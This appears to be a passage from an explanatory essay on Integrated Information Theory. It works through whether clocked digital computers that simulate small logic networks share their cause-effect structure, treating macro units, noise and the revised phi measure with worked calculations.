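In the second version, the table's output goes into buffers, and a clock opens the registers to the buffers on one tick in eight. On the other seven, the registers are closed and A′ keeps its state. We can then take any set of units that includes A′ and at least one other unit, leaving out the clock for now, and cut every signal A′ receives from the rest of the set.

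- If the registers are closed on the coming tick, the cut makes no difference to what A′ does next, and the loss on the effect side is 0.
- If they are open on the coming tick, they were closed on the previous one. The cut then makes no difference to how A′ came to be in its present state, and the loss on the cause side is 0.

φs counts the smaller of the two losses, so it is 0 at every tick. Adding the clock to the set doesn't help. The clock receives nothing from the other units, so cutting the signals that run to it from them is free as well.

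The second machine still simulates the swap pair perfectly, with one swap every eight ticks. But A′ and B′ are never part of the same complex. In the middle of a closed stretch, each is a complex by itself with a Φ of 2 ibits, like a self-copying unit. The software also no longer influences the structure. On closed ticks the table has no effect on the registers, whether it is the swap pair's table or another.

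The computer designed by Findlay and colleagues has the same arrangement of buffers and clocked registers on a larger scale, with more elaborate circuitry around it. This fits the finding that the registers and the clock are among its small complexes. The frequency dividers may well add more small complexes, since a chain of dividers works much like the binary counter from the previous section, in which each unit was a complex by itself.

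A defender of the study could reply that the first version of the small machine is unrealistic, because a register that looks up a table in a single tick would in practice consist of many simpler gates, whose delays would bring back the problem. This is probably right about ordinary hardware. But the verdict then depends on the details of how signals move from tick to tick, which raises the question of whether treating eight ticks as a single step, or a group of gates as a single unit, would restore the match.

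### A second simuland on the same computer

A single comparison cannot show whether PQRS is a special case. Perhaps the computer is fragmented when it carries out PQRS's function but would form a unified whole when running another program.

Findlay and colleagues therefore ran a second simuland on the computer, a four-unit system called WXYZ that follows Rule 110. This well-known rule applies to a row of cells that are each on or off. An off cell turns on if its right-hand neighbour is on, and an on cell stays on unless both its neighbours are on. For example, if four cells form a ring and only the last is on, the row goes from 0001 to 0011, then to 0111, then to 1101, and then back to 0111.

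Loading a different table into the program registers switches the computer from simulating PQRS to simulating WXYZ, with no change to its wiring. In this example, the new table's row for 0001 holds 0011. The computer then runs through the states of WXYZ as faithfully as it ran through those of PQRS.

The cause-effect structure of WXYZ differs substantially from that of PQRS, as expected given that their gates have different rules and connections. Marshall and colleagues say that the computer's structures remain simple and stereotyped. Tononi and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that these structures would be the same whichever system the computer simulated.

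Marshall and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for when two things can each vary without the other. PQRS and the computer have the same function but different structures, while the computer running two different programs has different functions but nearly the same structure. So on IIT's account, comparing a computer's function with another system's doesn't show whether their experiences are alike. Marshall and colleagues add that function and experience may well go together in humans, because evolution favoured nervous systems in which they do.

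This part of the study is again a calculation, and it covers two simulands. The claim that the structures stay the same for every program needs an argument from the wiring. That argument is straightforward for the small clocked machine, because the table can't affect the registers while they are closed, and they are closed on at least one side of every moment. For the 117-unit computer, one would have to check each loop in the same way to confirm that no program strengthens it.

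The second simuland matters to the dispute with functionalists because it tests whether the computer's cause-effect structure depends on its program. If it doesn't, the failure with PQRS wasn't a matter of bad programming, and better software can't give the computer a rich experience. The machine would have hardly any experience, and much the same experience, whether it ran a chess program, a weather model or a simulated brain.

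### Larger computers and universal ones

Marshall and colleagues claim that their result holds for computers of every size. This matters because a result limited to 117 logic gates, from which nobody would expect much experience, would have little bearing on real computers. They write that one can in principle extend the computer indefinitely to simulate larger systems and perform more sophisticated functions, and that the features that fragment it will persist. Tononi and colleagues likewise say that the conclusion depends on neither the size of the simulated system nor that of the computer.

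Such a claim requires a proof by induction, because nobody can compute φs for every machine. The proof starts from a machine known to be fragmented and shows that each enlargement leaves it fragmented. For the small clocked machine, the argument about A′ did not depend on the number of other registers or the contents of the program. The buffers and selecting circuitry only pass signals forward, so they form no loops among themselves, and each program unit depends only on itself. A machine built to the same plan with a million registers would therefore contain no complex of more than one unit, apart from its clock. Given IIT 4.0, this is a proof, but only for machines in which every added part repeats the same wiring. Enlarging the computer in another way, such as by letting the data rewrite the program, would create new loops, so the analysis would have to be repeated.

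The most direct way to enlarge the computer, storing a bigger table, also has a practical limit. A table for n binary units has 2ⁿ rows of n bits each, so four units need 64 bits and twenty need about 21 million. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table for even 300 binary units would have more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could simulate a nervous system this way. A usable simulator would instead store a short rule for each unit and apply the rules one unit at a time, which uses less memory but takes longer.

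In Rule 110, each cell's next state depends on only three cells, so eight bits are enough to store the rule for a row of any length. The rule is also Turing-complete, which means that with an unlimited row and enough time, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The cells' starting states encode both the program and its data. A computer that can simulate Rule 110 on longer and longer rows can therefore run any software, though extremely slowly.

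Tononi and colleagues describe the 117-gate machine as a simple universal computer. Strictly, no finite machine is Turing-complete, because some computations need more memory than it has, so the description properly applies to the whole series of ever larger machines built on the same principles. If fragmentation holds throughout that series, a computer can have the full range of functions that computers are capable of and still contain only trivial complexes. Its lack of experience would then not be due to a lack of ability. This would strongly separate intelligence from consciousness, but it depends on the induction that extends fragmentation to the larger machines, and it leaves open whether every universal computer must be fragmented.

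### From logic gates to neurons

Findlay and colleagues word the last step more cautiously than the others. They conclude that, according to IIT, a computer could simulate human behaviour without replicating human experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". The hedge is appropriate because simulating behaviour and simulating neurons are different tasks. A machine could reproduce what a person does without going through anything like the states of a brain. Simulating the neurons means keeping a separate record of each one's state, as the 117-unit computer does for P, Q, R and S.

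The second feat interests functionalists, but the case of PQRS suggests that, on IIT's account, it makes no difference to the machine's experience. P′ holds the state of P at every simulated step, but this doesn't make it part of a complex with Q′. The same would be true of a record of a neuron's state, which would sit in memory as a pattern of charges in a few transistors until the processor fetched and replaced it. Tononi and colleagues describe a computer simulating a brain that is making a decision. In their sketch, the computer's causal powers break up into many tiny complexes, each specified, say, by a few transistors arranged in a cycle, and none of these complexes corresponds to the decision.

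The sketch is a long extrapolation. Neurons vary continuously, interact through chemistry as well as electrical pulses, and respond partly at random, unlike logic gates that all change at the same tick. A digital simulation could therefore only approximate them, and would not be exactly equivalent to the brain in the way that the simulator is to PQRS, though a functionalist would probably not want to rest the whole defence on approximation errors. Nobody has computed whether any part of a brain is a complex, so the brain's side of the comparison is also missing.

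Real processors have many features that the 117-unit machine lacks. They work on many instructions at once, keep several copies of the same data, and adjust their operation to the results of earlier steps, all of which involves feedback. Most of this feedback is probably confined to small circuits between clocked registers, in which case the fragments would stay small. A commercial chip is unlikely to be one large complex, but that judgment is based on a resemblance between designs, not on a calculation.

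Marshall and colleagues restrict their conclusion in two ways. First, they apply it only to classical computers of the von Neumann type, and leave open what IIT implies for other hardware, such as neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the layout of nervous systems. Second, they say the study rules out only that a computer could be conscious in virtue of what it does. They think that whether a computer could be conscious in virtue of what it is, meaning its physical cause-effect power, still has to be studied machine by machine.

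*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), which defends a version of functionalism, calls the result "a sharp contemporary version of the simulation objection", the old complaint that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. The comparison is apt, but the study doesn't rely on intuition. IIT applies the same procedure to the simulator and the simuland, and would have counted the computer as a single conscious system if its φs had been high enough. The first version of the small machine is a simulator that does pass, with two registers that reproduce the structure of the swap pair.

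## Could the simulation match its simuland at a coarser grain?

The calculations on computers have so far treated single gates as the units and single ticks as the steps. A defender of the simulation can object that this grain is too fine, since nobody expects a gate inside a multiplexer to resemble a unit of PQRS. The registers, read once every eight ticks, go through the same states as PQRS and respond in the same way when someone flips one of them. If we treat each register, together with the circuitry that updates it, as one unit, and eight ticks as one step, we seem to have four units with exactly the TPM of PQRS. Perhaps the missing cause-effect structure exists at that grain.

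IIT can't rule out a match at a coarser grain in advance, because it allows coarse units in brains. Albantakis and colleagues list brain regions, groups of neurons, single neurons and molecules among the possible units of a conscious system. In *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) write that integrated information in conscious systems should peak at some macro scale. They studied the question in recordings from fruit flies, where earlier work had used logic gates. A group of gates might likewise form one unit of a computer, if a group of molecules can form one unit of a brain.

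### Two ways to form a macro unit

A micro unit is the smallest thing that anyone can set and observe separately. A macro unit is a group of micro units, or a single micro unit followed over several ticks, together with a rule that turns the micro states into one macro state.

In coarse-graining, a group's state depends only on how many of its parts are on. A pair might count as on when both parts are on, and as off in the states 00, 01 and 10. A rule that counted 01 as on and 10 as off would not be a coarse-graining, because it would depend on which part is on. This method suits similar parts, such as neighbouring neurons with the same connections.

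In black-boxing, a group of parts is treated as one unit whose state is that of a single output part at the end of the step, and the states of the other parts are ignored. For example, five gates that take three ticks to process a signal can form one black box, whose state is that of the fifth gate at the third tick. Black-boxing suits parts with different jobs, such as the molecules of a neuron or the gates of a processor. The objection about registers relies on black-boxing, with the register as the output part and the circuitry behind it hidden inside the box.

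Grouping can increase integrated information. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) compared small networks across grains of space and time. *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (Hoel, 2016), a dissertation that includes the study, reports that integrated information can peak at a coarser spatial grain, a longer time step, or both. This happens especially in networks that are noisy (one state can lead to several) or degenerate (several states lead to the same one). Grouping the states can make the transitions more reliable.

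Black-boxing can work even without noise. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) analysed three XOR gates, each of which turns on if exactly one of its two inputs was on. Each gate receives the states of the other two through relays that take one tick, so there are nine micro units. In the earlier version of IIT used in this study, Φ measured how much the weakest cut changes the whole cause-effect structure. It served the purpose that φs serves now, but its values aren't comparable with ibits.

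At the grain of single parts, Φ was 0.25. One relay's state gives no information about what its XOR gate will do, because that also depends on the other relay. Grouping each XOR gate with its two relays in a black box, and treating two ticks as one step, raised Φ to 1.875. At this grain, pairs of boxes jointly constrained the third, and these constraints overlapped, so every cut damaged all of them.

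A larger network in the same study had 55 NOR gates, which turn on only if all their inputs were off, arranged in five groups of eleven. Φ was 0.453 for the single gates and 2.333 when each group was treated as one unit over four ticks. At that coarser grain, each group computed the majority of its three inputs. Dividing the gates into twenty groups gave only 0.080, and most other groupings gave zero because there was no single time step over which all their groups affected one another. So a coarser grain can have much more integrated information than a finer one, but only for some groupings.

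*A macro agent and its actions* (2020) finds that the same minimal cut affects the cause-effect information less at the micro level than at the macro level. Groups of gates can therefore be more integrated than the gates themselves, which provides a precedent for the register reading.

### What counts as a legitimate unit

An analyst who could group parts freely could find almost any structure in almost any machine. The 2018 study therefore did not allow black boxes to overlap, since otherwise every open physical system would implement every computation. It tested the system as a whole for integration, by making cuts between micro units, but did not test each box separately.

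Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, fitted the method to IIT 4.0 and set stricter conditions. A legitimate macro unit has to meet all of these:

- It has exactly two states. With more, the unit could contain mechanisms that tell its states apart, and the system would get credit for causal power that belongs to a finer grain.
- Its parts, analysed as a system, have a φs above zero.
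- Its parts have a higher φs together than any smaller system one could build from them, at the same time step or a shorter one. Marshall and colleagues call this being "maximally irreducible within".
- It shares no parts with another unit of the same system, and no outside part carries signals on behalf of two units.

A unit doesn't need a higher φs than the larger sets that contain it. For example, a neuron can be a unit of a brain even if the brain has a much higher φs. The complex as a whole must still have a higher φs than every overlapping system, at every grain.

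A macro unit must be irreducible within so that analysts can't treat unrelated parts as one thing, which Albantakis and colleagues describe as a way to "make something out of nothing". *Intrinsic units* gives an example with four noisy units in a square, connected horizontally but not vertically. Each unit alone has a φs of 0.024 and each vertical pair has 0, so a vertical pair can't be a macro unit. Very weak vertical connections raise the pair's φs to 0.005, which is still below that of one member. The pair qualifies only when the vertical connections are strong.

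These conditions overturn some of the earlier results. In the XOR network, signals inside each box run only from the relays to the gate. The φs of the box's parts is therefore 0, so the box isn't a legitimate unit. The same holds for any one-way circuit, including most of the circuitry that computes a register's next state in an ordinary processor.

### Computing a macro TPM

The macro TPM has to come from interventions on the micro units, because there is no other way to set a macro unit to a state. Marshall and colleagues compute it in four steps:

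1. Replace with noise the micro connections that would give a part two roles, such as a part of one macro unit that passes on the influence of another.
2. Work out the probability of every sequence of micro states over the length of the macro step.
3. Average over the states of the parts outside the system, starting from what its present state implies about them.
4. Translate the sequences into macro states. To set a macro unit to a state, use every sequence of micro states that counts as that state, equally often.

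Their smallest example has two units, nothing outside them, and a macro step of one tick, so only the last step requires any work. A unit turns on with probability 0.95 if both units are on, 0.06 if only its neighbour is on, and 0.05 otherwise. The macro unit counts as on when both units are on.

We set the macro unit to off by setting the pair to 00, 01 and 10 equally often. Both units are then on at the next tick with probability 0.0025, 0.003 and 0.003 respectively, which averages to about 0.0028. We set the macro unit to on by setting the pair to 11, and both units are then on at the next tick with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

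| Present macro state | Probability of off next | Probability of on next |
|---|---|---|
| off | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| on | 0.098 | 0.902 |

The macro unit is off. Assuming both earlier states were equally likely, the probability that it was also off one tick ago is 0.997 ÷ (0.997 + 0.098), or 0.911. A randomly chosen macro state leads to off with probability 0.547. The formula for causes then gives 0.911 × log₂(0.997 ÷ 0.547) = 0.788 ibits. The effect value is slightly higher, and a single unit can't be cut, so φs is the cause value, 0.788. The two micro units have a φs of only 0.005 as a pair, because each depends so weakly on the other when both are off.

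Marshall and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger systems, both noisy.

| Micro units | Macro units | Highest φs among micro systems | φs of the macro system |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | one, on when both parts are on | 0.005 | 0.788 |
| four | two pairs, each on when both parts are on | 0.044 | 1.004 |
| eight | two black boxes of four, each read from one output part over two ticks | 0.135 | 1.118 |

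In the four-unit system, the members of each pair respond mainly to the state of the other pair, so grouping them removes much of the noise. In the eight-unit system, each half passes a signal through several parts and roughly copies the other half. A weak connection from the last part back to the first ones makes each half irreducible (φs = 0.030), so it qualifies as a unit, unlike the XOR boxes. Marshall and colleagues didn't test every possible grouping of the two larger systems, so another macro grain may have an even higher φs.

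### The same TPM gives the same structure

Once the macro TPMs are ready, the rest of the IIT 4.0 calculation is the same for groups of gates as for single gates. It uses no further information about the grain, the parts inside the units or the parts outside the system. Two systems with the same cause and effect TPMs, in corresponding states, therefore have the same φs and the same cause-effect structure, whatever their units consist of.

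This was less clear in the older version. *A macro agent and its actions* explains that the structure at a macro grain already depended only on the macro TPM, but the analyst still measured the integration of the whole by cutting between micro units. Two systems with the same macro TPM could therefore differ in Φ because their units differed internally.

The newer rule partly favours the defender of the simulation. If a computer's registers, with or without their circuitry, were legitimate macro units with exactly the same TPM as PQRS, they would have the same cause-effect structure as PQRS at that grain. An opponent who accepts IIT couldn't then object that the units were "only" groups of transistors.

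The only remaining obstacle would be an overlapping system, at the same grain or another, with a φs at least as high, because then the registers would not be the complex. If there were no such system, the simulator would contain the simuland's experience, according to IIT. So the objection depends on whether the grouping is legitimate, whether its TPM still matches after the four steps, and whether any overlapping system has a φs at least as high.

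### A machine that swaps in three ticks

We can check this on a machine small enough to analyse by hand, which is an invented illustration and not an example from the literature. It simulates the swap pair, whose two units A and B take each other's previous state. The machine has two data registers, A′ and B′, a temporary register T, and a counter. The counter consists of two binary units that cycle through three of their four states, and it determines which register changes at each tick. The others keep their states. (In the counter's unused fourth state, nothing changes.)

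| Moment | Action | A′ | B′ | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 1 | 0 | any |
| after tick 1 | T copies A′ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| after tick 2 | A′ copies B′ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| after tick 3 | B′ copies T | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we read A′ and B′ once every three ticks, they go from 10 to 01, as the swap pair does. They also match the swap pair from the other three states. If we flip a register at the start of a step, the machine continues as the swap pair would after the same flip.

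At the grain of single ticks, no two registers belong to the same complex. Only one register copies another at each tick, so influence among the registers runs one way. The registers never influence the counter, which serves as the machine's clock, so including it doesn't join them into a complex either. The counter's two units do depend on each other. They form the most integrated part of the machine, with a φs of 2 ibits, calculated in the same way as for the swap pair.

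We try to match the swap pair with two macro units, one read from A′ and one from B′, over three ticks. T and the counter serve both registers, so it isn't obvious where they belong.

| Unit read from A′ | Unit read from B′ | Are the parts separate? | Do both units have a φs above 0 within? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | B′ | yes | no, at most one of them at any moment |
| A′ and T | B′ | yes | no, the first never does |
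| A′, T and the counter | B′ | yes | no, the first never does |
| A′ and the counter | B′, T and the counter | no, both contain the counter | no, neither does |
| A′, T and the counter | B′ and a second counter | yes | no, neither does |

All of these groupings give each unit two states, and all but one keep the parts separate. They fail because their units are not irreducible within. When A′ and T form a unit, A′ may influence T, but T never influences A′. Adding the counter to the unit doesn't help, because the counter receives no input from the registers, and it has a φs of 2 ibits by itself, while the group has 0. Giving each register its own counter solves the problem of sharing, but the units are still not irreducible within.

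The first grouping comes closest. To qualify, a single register needs power over itself, so it must have kept its state on the last tick and be about to keep it on the next. At the start of a step, A′ meets this condition, but B′ does not because it has just copied T. After the first tick only B′ meets it, and after the second only T does. Two single registers therefore never qualify at the same moment, and any larger group that contains a register has a φs of 0.

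This could seem like an accident of timing that a small change would fix. Suppose the machine pauses for two ticks between swaps. Halfway through the pause, A′ and B′ have both kept their states for one tick and will keep them for another, so each has a φs of 1 ibit. With T and the counter outside the system, both registers then meet the requirement that every other grouping failed.

But the macro TPM no longer matches. When we compute the next state of one macro unit, the procedure replaces all inputs to the parts of the other macro unit with noise, including the inputs by which a register keeps its own state. Suppose we set A′ and ask what B′ will be at the end of the step. One tick later A′ is random, and T copies this random state and passes it on to B′. The influence of A′ on B′ has disappeared, and so has that of B′ on A′, which reads it later still. Assigning T and the counter to one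 register or the other doesn't restore either influence. (In the original machine, with no rest, assigning both to A′ preserves its influence on B′, because T copies A′ on the first tick. But the influence in the other direction is still lost.)

Marshall and colleagues argue for this rule on the grounds that if parts of one macro unit could carry signals for another, the system would get credit twice for the same micro interactions. A critic could reply that a register that only holds its own state for a tick isn't carrying another unit's signal. The dispute matters because this rule about which micro connections to replace with noise is all that prevents the simulator from matching the swap pair. If the procedure let registers hold their states, the resting machine would have exactly the swap pair's macro TPM. Its two registers would have a φs of 2 ibits together, against 1 ibit for either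 alone, and at that moment they would have the swap pair's cause-effect structure.

The 117-gate computer needs its own analysis because its registers also rest for several ticks and its circuitry combines their signals in more complicated ways. But the three-tick machine shows why reading the right states at the right times isn't enough. The register table comes from running the whole machine, whereas the macro TPM includes only the influence that the proposed units have on one another under IIT's rules.

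This analysis assumes IIT 4.0 as published in 2023. Under the revision by Mayner and colleagues, a deterministic machine like this one would have no legitimate macro units, because no group of its parts would have a φs above zero. In machines with some noise, the grain may matter more than under the 2023 version. Mayner and colleagues point out that a macro unit can have real alternatives even when its parts are nearly deterministic, because many micro states count as the same macro state.

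### Is the choice of one grain arbitrary?

A functionalist may find these rules irrelevant. The description in terms of registers is true, it supports interventions, and programmers couldn't work without it. The description in terms of gates is also true, so the functionalist may ask why only one of them should determine what the machine experiences.

IIT answers by applying its exclusion rule to grains as well. An experience is definite, so it belongs to only one grain, the one with the highest φs. Allowing several grains at once would also count the same causal power several times. Marshall and colleagues claim only that one grain accounts for the experience, and don't deny that other grains are real for an observer. Neurons, synapses and proteins may each be local peaks of φs, with more integrated information than slightly finer or coarser grains, and a scientist who wants to know how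 a brain works needs all of them.

They add that this would explain why we see motion in a film shown at thirty frames per second but don't notice single neurons firing. If the units of the conscious part of the brain were minicolumns, which are narrow columns of neurons, a step might last about 30 milliseconds. This roughly matches estimates of the interval below which people perceive separate stimuli as simultaneous. The theory also predicts that changing the timing or rate of a neuron's firing should not change the experience as long as every macro unit stays in the same state, even if the change has clear effects elsewhere in the brain.

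So an observer can't choose the grain as he likes. A TPM and the rules normally determine a single grain, and the prediction about firing gives experimenters something to look for. But this answer only persuades someone who already accepts that existence comes in degrees and that the highest degree excludes the rest. A functionalist can agree that experiences are definite and look for the reason in the computation. No one can yet find the grain for a brain, either. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have the full micro TPM, so the theory can at most guide guesses about likely units.

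The winning grain also depends on details of the formula. In the two-unit example above, the macro unit scores 0.788 and its parts score 0.005. Under the revised measure, φs can't exceed −log₂ of the probability of the state that the system specifies. The macro unit stays off with probability 0.997, so its φs falls to about 0.004 and the micro pair wins. Mayner and colleagues varied the units' noise and found that the macro unit wins only when the probability of turning on from the off state is above 0.096, whereas the original example used 0.05. The system and its behaviour are the same in both calculations, but its experience belongs to one macro unit according to one version of the theory and to two micro units according to the other.

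## What does randomness change in the comparison?

A neuron that receives the same input twice may fire one time and not the other. Engineers design digital computers to prevent this kind of variation. A simulator therefore can't copy a nervous system state for state, the way the 117-unit computer copied PQRS. It usually has to draw random numbers, and it can match at most the probability of each next state. Even that match holds only at a macro level, because simulating one neuron takes many transistors working over many ticks.

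If a simulator had legitimate macro units with the simuland's TPM, its cause-effect structure would match the simuland's. But two systems can seem to have the same probabilities and still have different TPMs, depending on where the randomness comes from.

### Where the randomness comes from

A unit is noisy in itself if its next state can vary even when everything that affects it is in the same state. Its micro TPM then contains probabilities between 0 and 1, no matter how finely we describe the system.

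A system can also seem random only because its description leaves out micro states. For example, a system might have two deterministic units, A and B. A copies B's previous state, and B turns on if either unit was on. If we treat the pair as one macro unit that is on only when both parts are on, "off" covers 00, 01 and 10. Only 01 leads to 11, so the macro unit turns on from "off" one time in three if those states are equally likely, although nothing in the system is random.

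If an experimenter switches this macro unit off by turning off only A, it will be on again at the next tick, but if they turn off only B, it will still be off. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) describes interventions on grouped variables as typically ill-defined for this reason. IIT removes the ambiguity by giving equal weight to all the micro states behind a macro state, but the resulting probabilities can differ from those anyone would observe. Left alone, this pair soon settles into 00 or 11 and stays there, so an observer would never see the macro unit turn on after that.

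Most simulations use a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that steps through a very long sequence of states and produces numbers that look random. It produces the same numbers whenever it is restarted from the same state. Its randomness is also only apparent, but the hidden state is stored in a definite part of the machine, often far from the registers that use the numbers.

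### Two noisy swap pairs

We can add noise to the swap pair by letting each unit take the opposite of its partner's previous state 10% of the time. The two units can make their errors independently, or a single random bit can make both err together. From state 10, where a correct swap leads to 01, the probabilities are:

| Next state | Independent errors | One shared random bit |
|---|---|---|
| 01 (both units correct) | 81% | 90% |
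| 11 (only A wrong) | 9% | 0% |
| 00 (only B wrong) | 9% | 0% |
| 10 (both wrong) | 1% | 10% |

Each unit is correct 90% of the time in both versions, so tests on one unit at a time would not distinguish them.

### How much has to match

Two systems match in the weakest statistical sense when they have the same long-run frequencies, the fractions of time spent in each state. The pair with independent errors spends a quarter of its time in each of its four states. So do two fair coins tossed at every tick, although neither coin affects the other.

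A match in observed transitions is stronger. Suppose we record a long run of the noisy pair and replay it on two lamps. After state 10, the lamps go to 01 about 81% of the time, just as the pair did. But if we switch one lamp by hand, the replay continues unchanged, whereas switching one member of the pair would change what the other did next. A simulator fitted only to recordings of a brain might likewise match the brain's observed transitions but not its responses to intervention.

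A still stronger match is one in transition probabilities under intervention, where we set the whole system to each of its states and see what follows. Even this match doesn't determine how the states divide into units. Suppose a system has two units, X and Y. Y always keeps its state. X turns on if exactly one of the two was on, and off otherwise, but 10% of the time it does the opposite. We can pair this system's states with those of the swap pair with the shared bit, so that X is on when A is on, and Y is on when A and B differ. All the transition probabilities then agree. But X doesn't affect Y, so cutting the connection from X to Y changes nothing, and the system's φs is 0.

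IIT requires the strongest match, in which the units correspond one to one and each responds to every system state with the same probabilities as its partner. A table of whole-system states isn't enough, because the calculation cuts the inputs of particular units. The probabilities must also come from intervening on the system, as in any transition probability matrix (TPM).

### Why the units must be independent of one another

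A unit-by-unit match is enough only if the units' tables together determine the behaviour of the whole. IIT guarantees this by assuming conditional independence, which means that, given the system's present state, the probability of a joint next state is the product of the units' own probabilities. The pair with independent errors satisfies this assumption because the probability that both units are correct at once is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the pair with the shared bit, that probability is 0.9, so the assumption fails.

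Marshall and colleagues explain the assumption as a ban on "instantaneous causation". If two units' next states are correlated even when we know the full previous state, then either one unit affects the other within a single tick, or the description omits something that affects both. Neither should happen in a complete description, though they allow that quantum systems may be an exception. So IIT can't be applied to the pair with the shared bit until the description includes the bit's source.

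Including randomness changes the result. Suppose a simulator has two registers that swap their states at every tick, and a pseudo-random generator that determines when they make errors. The generator runs through a fixed cycle of states, a tenth of which trigger an error. The registers don't affect the generator, so cutting the signals from them to it makes no difference. The generator therefore can't belong to a complex with the registers and counts as background.

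The generator's present state determines whether the registers will err on the next tick. From it we can also work out the generator's previous state, which determined whether they erred on the last tick. The registers' cause and effect TPMs therefore contain only zeros and ones, and the 10% error rate disappears. This is true whether the registers share a generator or have one each. Sharing one violates conditional independence only if we leave the generator out, because including it removes the randomness that the units would share.

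A physical source of random bits can do worse. Suppose the source is a single binary unit that is on at a random 10% of ticks and makes both registers err on the next tick. IIT's procedure for finding causes starts by treating all earlier states of the whole machine as equally likely. For either earlier state of the source, exactly one earlier state of the registers would have led to their present state, so the present state gives no information about whether they have just erred. The calculation therefore assigns equal probability to the source having been on or off, which makes each register's past input equally likely to have been either value. The registers specify no cause, so their φs is 0.

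| Source of the 10% errors | φs of the pair under IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|
| noise in each unit | 1.37 ibits |
| pseudo-random generator outside the units | 2 ibits |
| one random binary unit outside them | 0 |

The first value is 0.81 × log₂(0.81 ÷ 0.25), which is the earlier calculation with 0.81 in place of 1. An observer who could see only the registers would find each one correct 90% of the time in all three arrangements.

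A defender of the simulation could put the generators inside the macro units. To set a macro unit to a state, the analyst would then go through every state of its generators, so the macro TPM would again have probabilities between 0 and 1. But two macro units can't share a part, so each would need its own generator. Each unit would also have to be irreducible within, which it isn't if the rest of the unit has no effect on its generator. An ordinary simulation, in which every simulated neuron gets its random numbers from one routine, meets neither requirement.

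### The revised φs

Noise in the units lowers φs under the 2023 version of IIT, but Mayner and colleagues now argue that some uncertainty is necessary. They consider a single unit that always keeps its state. An experimenter can switch it on and off and conclude that it copies its own state. But when the unit is on and left alone, it can only stay on, and they hold that something with no alternatives can't make a difference to itself.

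They call the availability of alternatives intrinsic differentiation. With e and c as the effect and cause that the system specifies in its present state s,

differentiation(effect) = −log₂ p(e | s)

differentiation(cause) = −log₂ q(c | s)

Both are 0 when the outcome is certain and grow as it becomes less probable. The old intrinsic information keeps its formula under a new name, intrinsic specification. The new intrinsic information, ii, is the smallest of four values, namely differentiation and specification for the cause and for the effect. The revised φs is then

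φs = min( φc, φe, ii )

where φc and φe are the losses at the minimum partition, as before. For a single unit that keeps its state with probability p, this gives the smaller of p × log₂(2p) and −log₂ p. Mayner and colleagues find the highest value, 0.427 ibits, at p = 0.744. A perfectly reliable memory bit, which had a φs of 1 ibit in 2023, now has none.

The swap pair with independent errors follows the same pattern. Mayner and colleagues revised φs but not the formulas for distinctions and relations, so we can compute Φ as before.

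| Error rate of each unit | φs, 2023 | φs, revised | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 (no complex under the revision) |
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 0.003 | 3.99 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.30 | 3.05 |
| 23% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.92 |

The revised φs peaks at an error rate of about 23% and returns to 0 at 50%, where the units no longer affect each other.

In larger systems, intrinsic information peaks at even lower certainty. Mayner and colleagues consider systems that go to one favoured state with probability p and to all others with equal probability. By their formulas, intrinsic information in such a system with ten binary units is highest, at 2 ibits, when p is only 25%. The favoured state is still hundreds of times more probable than any other single state. They connect this balance to evidence that brains operate between rigid order and disorder. The connection is suggestive, but many other accounts of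 the brain fit the same evidence.

Too much noise can also change which units form a complex. One example is a reanalysed six-unit network with an adjustable parameter, K, that makes the units more deterministic as it rises. The whole network was a complex when K was above about 0.775, but it broke up into pairs below that. The old measure also accounts for the break-up. Differentiation begins to limit φs only when K exceeds about 2.84.

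### The macro example

The revision also affects which grain wins, as the two-unit example from the previous section showed. There, each unit turned on with probability 0.05 when both were off. If p replaces 0.05, the other two probabilities of turning on, 0.06 and 0.95, become p + 0.01 and 1 − p. At three values of p, the formulas give:

| p | Macro unit, 2023 | Macro unit, revised | Pair of micro units, either version |
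|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.788 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.229 | 0.139 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.007 |

When p is small, the macro unit hardly ever turns on, because both parts must turn on at once. It therefore has almost no alternative to staying off, and its revised φs is tiny. As p rises, it gains alternatives, which explains Mayner and colleagues' finding that the macro unit wins the comparison from the threshold of 0.096 up to 0.5.

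Both grains in this example describe the same device. Making its parts more reliable, as a chip designer would, can move the complex from the macro grain to the micro grain. A simulator that matched its simuland at the macro grain could therefore stop matching it after its hardware was improved.

### Comparisons with a deterministic simuland

In a fully deterministic system, the specified effect has probability 1, and −log₂ 1 = 0, so the revised φs is 0 however the system's parts are connected. Analyzing the system at a coarser grain doesn't change this, because no group of its parts would qualify as a macro unit.

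Under the revision, then, none of the deterministic systems described so far, from the swap pair to PQRS and its simulator, is an example of the same function but different experiences.

Adding noise to the units of the simuland would probably make the examples complexes again. At an error rate of 0.1%, the swap pair is again a complex with almost its old structure, although its φs is only 0.003. PQRS should behave similarly. The computer would need a new calculation, because the argument that certain cuts make no difference relied on certainty about whether a register had been open or closed one tick earlier, and errors in the clock would make that slightly uncertain.

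The jump at zero is awkward for the revised theory. As the error rate of the swap pair falls towards zero, Φ rises towards 4, but at exactly zero the experience disappears. A defender can fairly reply that no physical device is perfectly deterministic, so the jump occurs only in idealised models. But then the revision doesn't show that real computers lack complexes. A transistor that errs once in 10¹⁵ ticks makes φs tiny but not zero, and a complex needs only a higher φs than the sets that overlap it, so the case against a real computer must still rest on its wiring.

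### How close is close enough?

No simulation of a brain would match every probability exactly. If an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, any difference in structure is a difference in experience, so an approximate match is never strictly phenomenally equivalent. The difference could still be very small. If a simulator of the noisy swap pair erred 11% of the time instead of 10%, it would have the same two distinctions and two self-relations, each about 3% weaker, and its Φ would be 2.96 instead of 3.05.

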